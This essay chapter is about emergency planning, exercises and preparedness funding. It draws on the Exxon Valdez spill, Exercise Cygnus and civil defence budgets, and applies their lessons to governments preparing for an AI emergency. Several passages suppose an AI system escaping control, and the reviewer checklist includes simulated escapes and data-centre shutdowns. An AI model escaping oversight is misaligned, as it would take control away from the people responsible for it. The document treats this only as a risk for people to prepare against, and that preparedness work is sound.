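The Exxon Valdez hit a reef just after midnight on 24 March 1989 and lost about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, the pipeline operator, had planned to reach a spill within five hours, but its response barge was out of service with the equipment unloaded and took more than 12 hours to arrive. By noon on the second day, Alyeska had begun, without consulting the state, to hand the response to Exxon, which had no organisation in Valdez. Crews had collected little when a storm scattered the oil on the third night. They eventually recovered perhaps a seventh of the spill.

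*A Report to the President*, the federal account of the spill, blames complacency after more than 8,700 safe shipments. That record could not rule out an average of one serious accident every four years. Tankers were making roughly 750 voyages a year, so that rate would mean a 1 in 2,900 chance of a serious accident on each voyage, and a run of 8,700 safe voyages would still happen about one time in 20.

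After the Exxon Valdez spill, the state gave Alyeska 38 days to provide a response crew of 12 at all hours, two escort vessels for every loaded tanker, and equipment to recover 10,000 barrels a day. Crews also had to start containing any spill within two hours. This plan is much better because an inspector can count the crew and time the boats. But a plan can pass every test and still be too small. At 10,000 barrels a day, crews would have needed 26 days to collect what the Exxon Valdez lost.

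### What planning achieves when the plan fails

Dwight Eisenhower said in 1957 that plans are worthless but planning is everything. On this view, Clarke should judge the planning rather than the written plans, because people who plan together learn whom to call and what the others can do, and they can use that knowledge in a disaster nobody foresaw.

On 11 September 2001 New York lost its emergency operations centre, which was in a building next to the twin towers. No plan covered this loss, but the city's preparations made it much easier to improvise. The sociologists James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf studied how staff set up a replacement on a Hudson River pier within days. The city had already arranged to use the pier for a bioterrorism exercise on 12 September, and many of the people who gathered there had worked together before.

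Ministers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Operation Yellowhammer, Britain's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about its supply chains. But the Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes how Yellowhammer took staff away from pandemic planning, so the net effect is hard to judge.

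A 2017 review by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that health-emergency exercises improve participants' knowledge and confidence, but it found much less evidence about performance in real emergencies.

Eisenhower's argument is a good defence of planning, but people make contacts only by taking part, so a plan that a consultant writes and an official files achieves almost nothing. New York's staff also had days to improvise, while officials facing an escaped AI system might have hours. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House which found that officials built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand. They recommend that governments check now which contacts they have with AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators.

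### Designing an exercise that can fail

Many exercises, like RAND's Robot Insurgency, are discussions around a table. Organisers have to make people actually carry out the plan to find out whether anyone would answer the phone.

A good exercise starts without notice. Participants might know the month, but not that the first call will come at 3 am on a public holiday. The people who would make the decisions in a real emergency should take part, because an official playing the minister may sign a shutdown order much more readily than the minister would. Partway through, the organisers should switch off ordinary phones and email. Observers record the time of every step, and afterwards a named person takes responsibility for each correction.

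The table shows what the record of an AI exercise might look like, with invented results.

| Step | Target | Result | Correction and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty officer answers the developer's call | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | None |
| Lead official declares a provisional emergency | 30 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes | Let deputies declare one; head of the crisis unit, by 1 March |
| Officials reach the ten largest data-centre operators | 1 hour | Seven in an hour, the last after six | Require a staffed night line; head of the digital regulator, by 1 June |
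| Team moves to backup radios | 15 minutes | Failed, batteries flat | Test weekly; communications manager, from Monday |
| One operator isolates a test hall | 30 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes | Rewrite the procedure and repeat the test; the operator's safety director, by 1 April |

The participants also have to be able to lose. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper played the enemy and sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers returned the ships to play and restricted what he could do next. They had reason to continue because thousands of people were waiting to train, but the later result was weak evidence of whether the fleet could survive such an enemy. The Covid-19 Inquiry recommends having outside experts challenge the design of an exercise, which makes it harder for organisers to avoid the scenarios they fear.

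One successful test is weak evidence that a plan will work. If an inspector rings 20 data-centre operators at night and all of them answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in seven. After 60 successful calls, the rate is unlikely to be above one in 20. These figures assume that the calls are independent, so the inspector should spread them over different nights. Frequent small tests can supply this evidence cheaply, which leaves the full exercise for checking whether the parts of the plan work together.

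### What happened to the lessons of Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people from the British government, the health service, local emergency bodies and prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus. The three-day exercise was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The exercise report listed 22 lessons and concluded that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

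| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Ministers discuss pandemic influenza without mentioning the main conclusion. Their committee never meets again |
| March–April 2017 | Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Its work plan omits three matters ministers had raised, including more radical ways to slow a virus |
| August 2017 | The head of the government's emergency planning secretariat warns that the work lacks resources |
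| April 2018 | Ministers report progress, but the work is about a year late |
| November 2018 – November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| January 2020 | The board meets again on the 23rd, with COVID-19 already spreading in China |
| June 2020 | Eight lessons are complete, six are partly complete and eight are still in progress |

The last row comes from the government's tally, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published. Officials had finished a draft emergency law and some of the work on managing deaths, but not the plans for how hospitals and social care would cope with a surge. They had a warning from Cygnus that care homes would need support if hospitals moved patients into them. In the month from mid-March 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without testing them for the virus.

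Yellowhammer explains some of the delay, but the Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, testified that the board's existence had reassured him "that essentially everything was in hand". Clarke's argument therefore applies to committees as well as documents. Hancock could have learned more from the number of lessons completed than from the board's existence.

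Completing all 22 would have helped, but it would not have given Britain mass testing or contact tracing. Because the exercise began in the seventh week, nobody practised stopping the virus early. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the groups that coordinate emergency services in each area, took part. The association representing local councils obtained the report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court.

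### What Britain tested in 2026

The Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every exercise and an action plan within six. Ministers accepted the aim but said the largest exercises might take up to 12 months, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*.

Britain ran Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025. A minister had described it beforehand as the first full national pandemic exercise in nearly a decade (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) calls it the largest in British history. Initial findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, but the Cabinet Office aimed to finish the full report in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise.

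In 2026 officials also assessed all 23 national response capabilities against the reasonable worst-case scenarios that the government uses for planning. For the first time, a separate team tried to find faults in the assessment. The Cabinet Office says the government is addressing "systemic findings" but has not published them, so nobody outside government can tell how many capabilities fell short. Its reference to "comprehensive sessions" on the capabilities suggests discussion rather than timed drills.

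Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But the government could show the findings to a parliamentary committee in private and publish only the number of gaps found and the number closed. The Cygnus tally provided this information in three numbers, which would have been more useful in 2018 than in 2020.

Mengesha and colleagues think this assessment is currently the only way Britain could prepare for a sudden AI emergency. They point out that no organisation is responsible for working out which capabilities Britain would need to respond to one.

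The Inquiry also wanted an independent statutory body to examine preparedness. The government is instead convening panels of outside experts to scrutinise plans for the most significant risks in the classified assessment, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Resilience Academy* (2026). The panels may be rigorous, but the government can stop convening them. They may also never examine a loss of control over AI, because officials keep those scenarios on a separate list.

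### Why the money runs out

Yoshpe found that American politicians took an interest in civil defence mainly during crises, and that after three decades the country still had only a marginal programme. A minister's incentives explain much of this. A disaster with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has a 92 per cent chance of not happening during a four-year term, so a minister who spends money preparing for it will probably have no visible benefit to point to.

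In a 2009 study, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra examined how voters affect these incentives. They used data from American counties from 1985 to 2004 to estimate how federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness changed the presidential vote for the president's party, allowing for the damage each county had suffered. Relief spending won votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. The government spent an average of about $195 million a year on preparedness over the period, and about $3 billion a year on relief.

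The result for preparedness is weaker than the one for relief. The sums were so small that most voters could hardly have noticed them, so the study can't show how people would react to a large, visible programme. The estimate of $15 is also uncertain, because governments don't choose at random where to spend. In 2019 the National Institute of Building Sciences used engineering models to estimate that federal grants save about $6 per dollar. That is still a very good return, but neither figure applies to AI, which has no record of past disasters to compare.

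Later research suggests that voters pay more attention than Healy and Malhotra's result implies, though mostly after a disaster. In 2011 John Gasper and Andrew Reeves found that American voters punished presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid, and rewarded the governors who had asked. The same year, Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller reported that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the ruling party's vote by seven percentage points in affected areas. A quarter of that gain remained in 2005, and none in 2009. If gratitude for visible help fades within two elections, politicians can expect little reward for preventing a disaster.

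Successful preparation can also look like waste. Governments and companies spent about $300 billion fixing computers that might have failed on 1 January 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. They had some evidence for this, because countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. But those countries were using software that others had already repaired.

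Years without a disaster are a reason to cut spending a little. Suppose officials think the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent, an average of 3 per cent. After 18 years without one, they should lower that average by about a quarter, to 2.3 per cent. American civil defence appropriations fell by 86 per cent in real terms in the 18 years after Kennedy's programme. Other things had changed, including the size of the Soviet arsenal, but the absence of war could not by itself justify a cut that deep.

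### Protecting the budget

Governments have tried several ways to keep preparedness funded when public interest fades.

| Remedy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-year fund | In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years of buying medicines against biological and similar attacks | When the ten years ended, the purchases depended on annual budgets |
| Statutory duty | The 2022 US law on catastrophic risks requires a strategy for meeting basic needs | It sets no deadline for the strategy |
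| Independent audit | Since the Exxon Valdez spill, a citizens' council that the oil industry pays for has reviewed spill plans in Prince William Sound | Auditors can expose a gap but can't pay to close it |
| Levy on the industry | American nuclear operators pay fees that fund FEMA's reviews of emergency plans around their plants | The industry may press for weaker reviews, and income falls if firms close |

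A fund also needs a government willing to spend it. A 2018 American law allowed FEMA to set aside up to 6 per cent of its estimated post-disaster grants for preparedness. This tied preparedness funding to disaster relief, which is more popular. FEMA cancelled the resulting programme in April 2025. A federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful that December, but towns had already lost months of work.

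The nuclear levy is the best model for AI because it includes tests and penalties. Operators and local authorities must hold a joint exercise every two years, FEMA assesses it, and the nuclear regulator can shut a plant whose emergency plan is inadequate. Attaching such conditions to an AI levy would also reduce moral hazard. Even so, Clarke counted reactor evacuation plans among what he called fantasy documents. Officials can rehearse opening an emergency centre every two years without finding out whether a hundred thousand frightened people would follow the evacuation routes.

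The Netherlands applies all four remedies to flood defence: a dedicated national fund, legal safety standards for dykes, regular inspections, and local water authorities that raise their own taxes. Dutch voters need less persuading because they remember a 1953 flood that killed more than 1,800 people, and because much of the country lies below sea level. A government preparing for AI failures can't rely on such a memory. It could begin with a levy to cover running costs, a legal duty to hold an exercise by a fixed date, and an outside auditor who publishes how many corrections remain open.

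### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer should accept only evidence from the past year and treat "in progress" as "no". A high total score can be misleading, because the whole response may fail if one capability is missing.

| Question | Evidence that would satisfy a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Do the planners know what the plan cannot do? | A written list of scenarios in which it fails, with the assumption that breaks in each |
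| Would a developer notice an escape? | Results of an unannounced test with a harmless simulated escape, including the time until staff paused the system |
| Can a developer reach the government at any hour? | A log of monthly calls to the emergency number, with the time each took to answer |
| Is someone ready to take command? | The names of a lead official and two deputies, each of whom has led an exercise |
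| Can the government legally order a shutdown? | A draft order and a legal opinion that it covers models still in testing |
| Can officials reach every large data-centre operator? | A timed test on a holiday night, with a list of those who did not answer |
| Can operators obey the order? | A witnessed shutdown of a working facility, including its backup generators, timed from the order |
| Can responders work without ordinary networks? | A record of decisions they sent and confirmed with phones and email switched off |
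| Can officials call off a false alarm? | A prepared cancellation message and the time taken to send it in a drill |
| How long could people manage during a shutdown? | An inspector's count of food, fuel and medicine in days, and a trial delivery to one district |
| Can essential services restart safely? | A timed rebuild of one important system from offline copies |
| Will emergency powers end? | Expiry dates in the law, and a rehearsal in which legislators met and voted without the internet |
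| Does anyone act on the lessons? | Every correction from the last two exercises, with its owner, its deadline and an outsider's confirmation that it works |
| Will the plan last? | The full cost of all the essential capabilities, and at least three years of committed funding to cover it |
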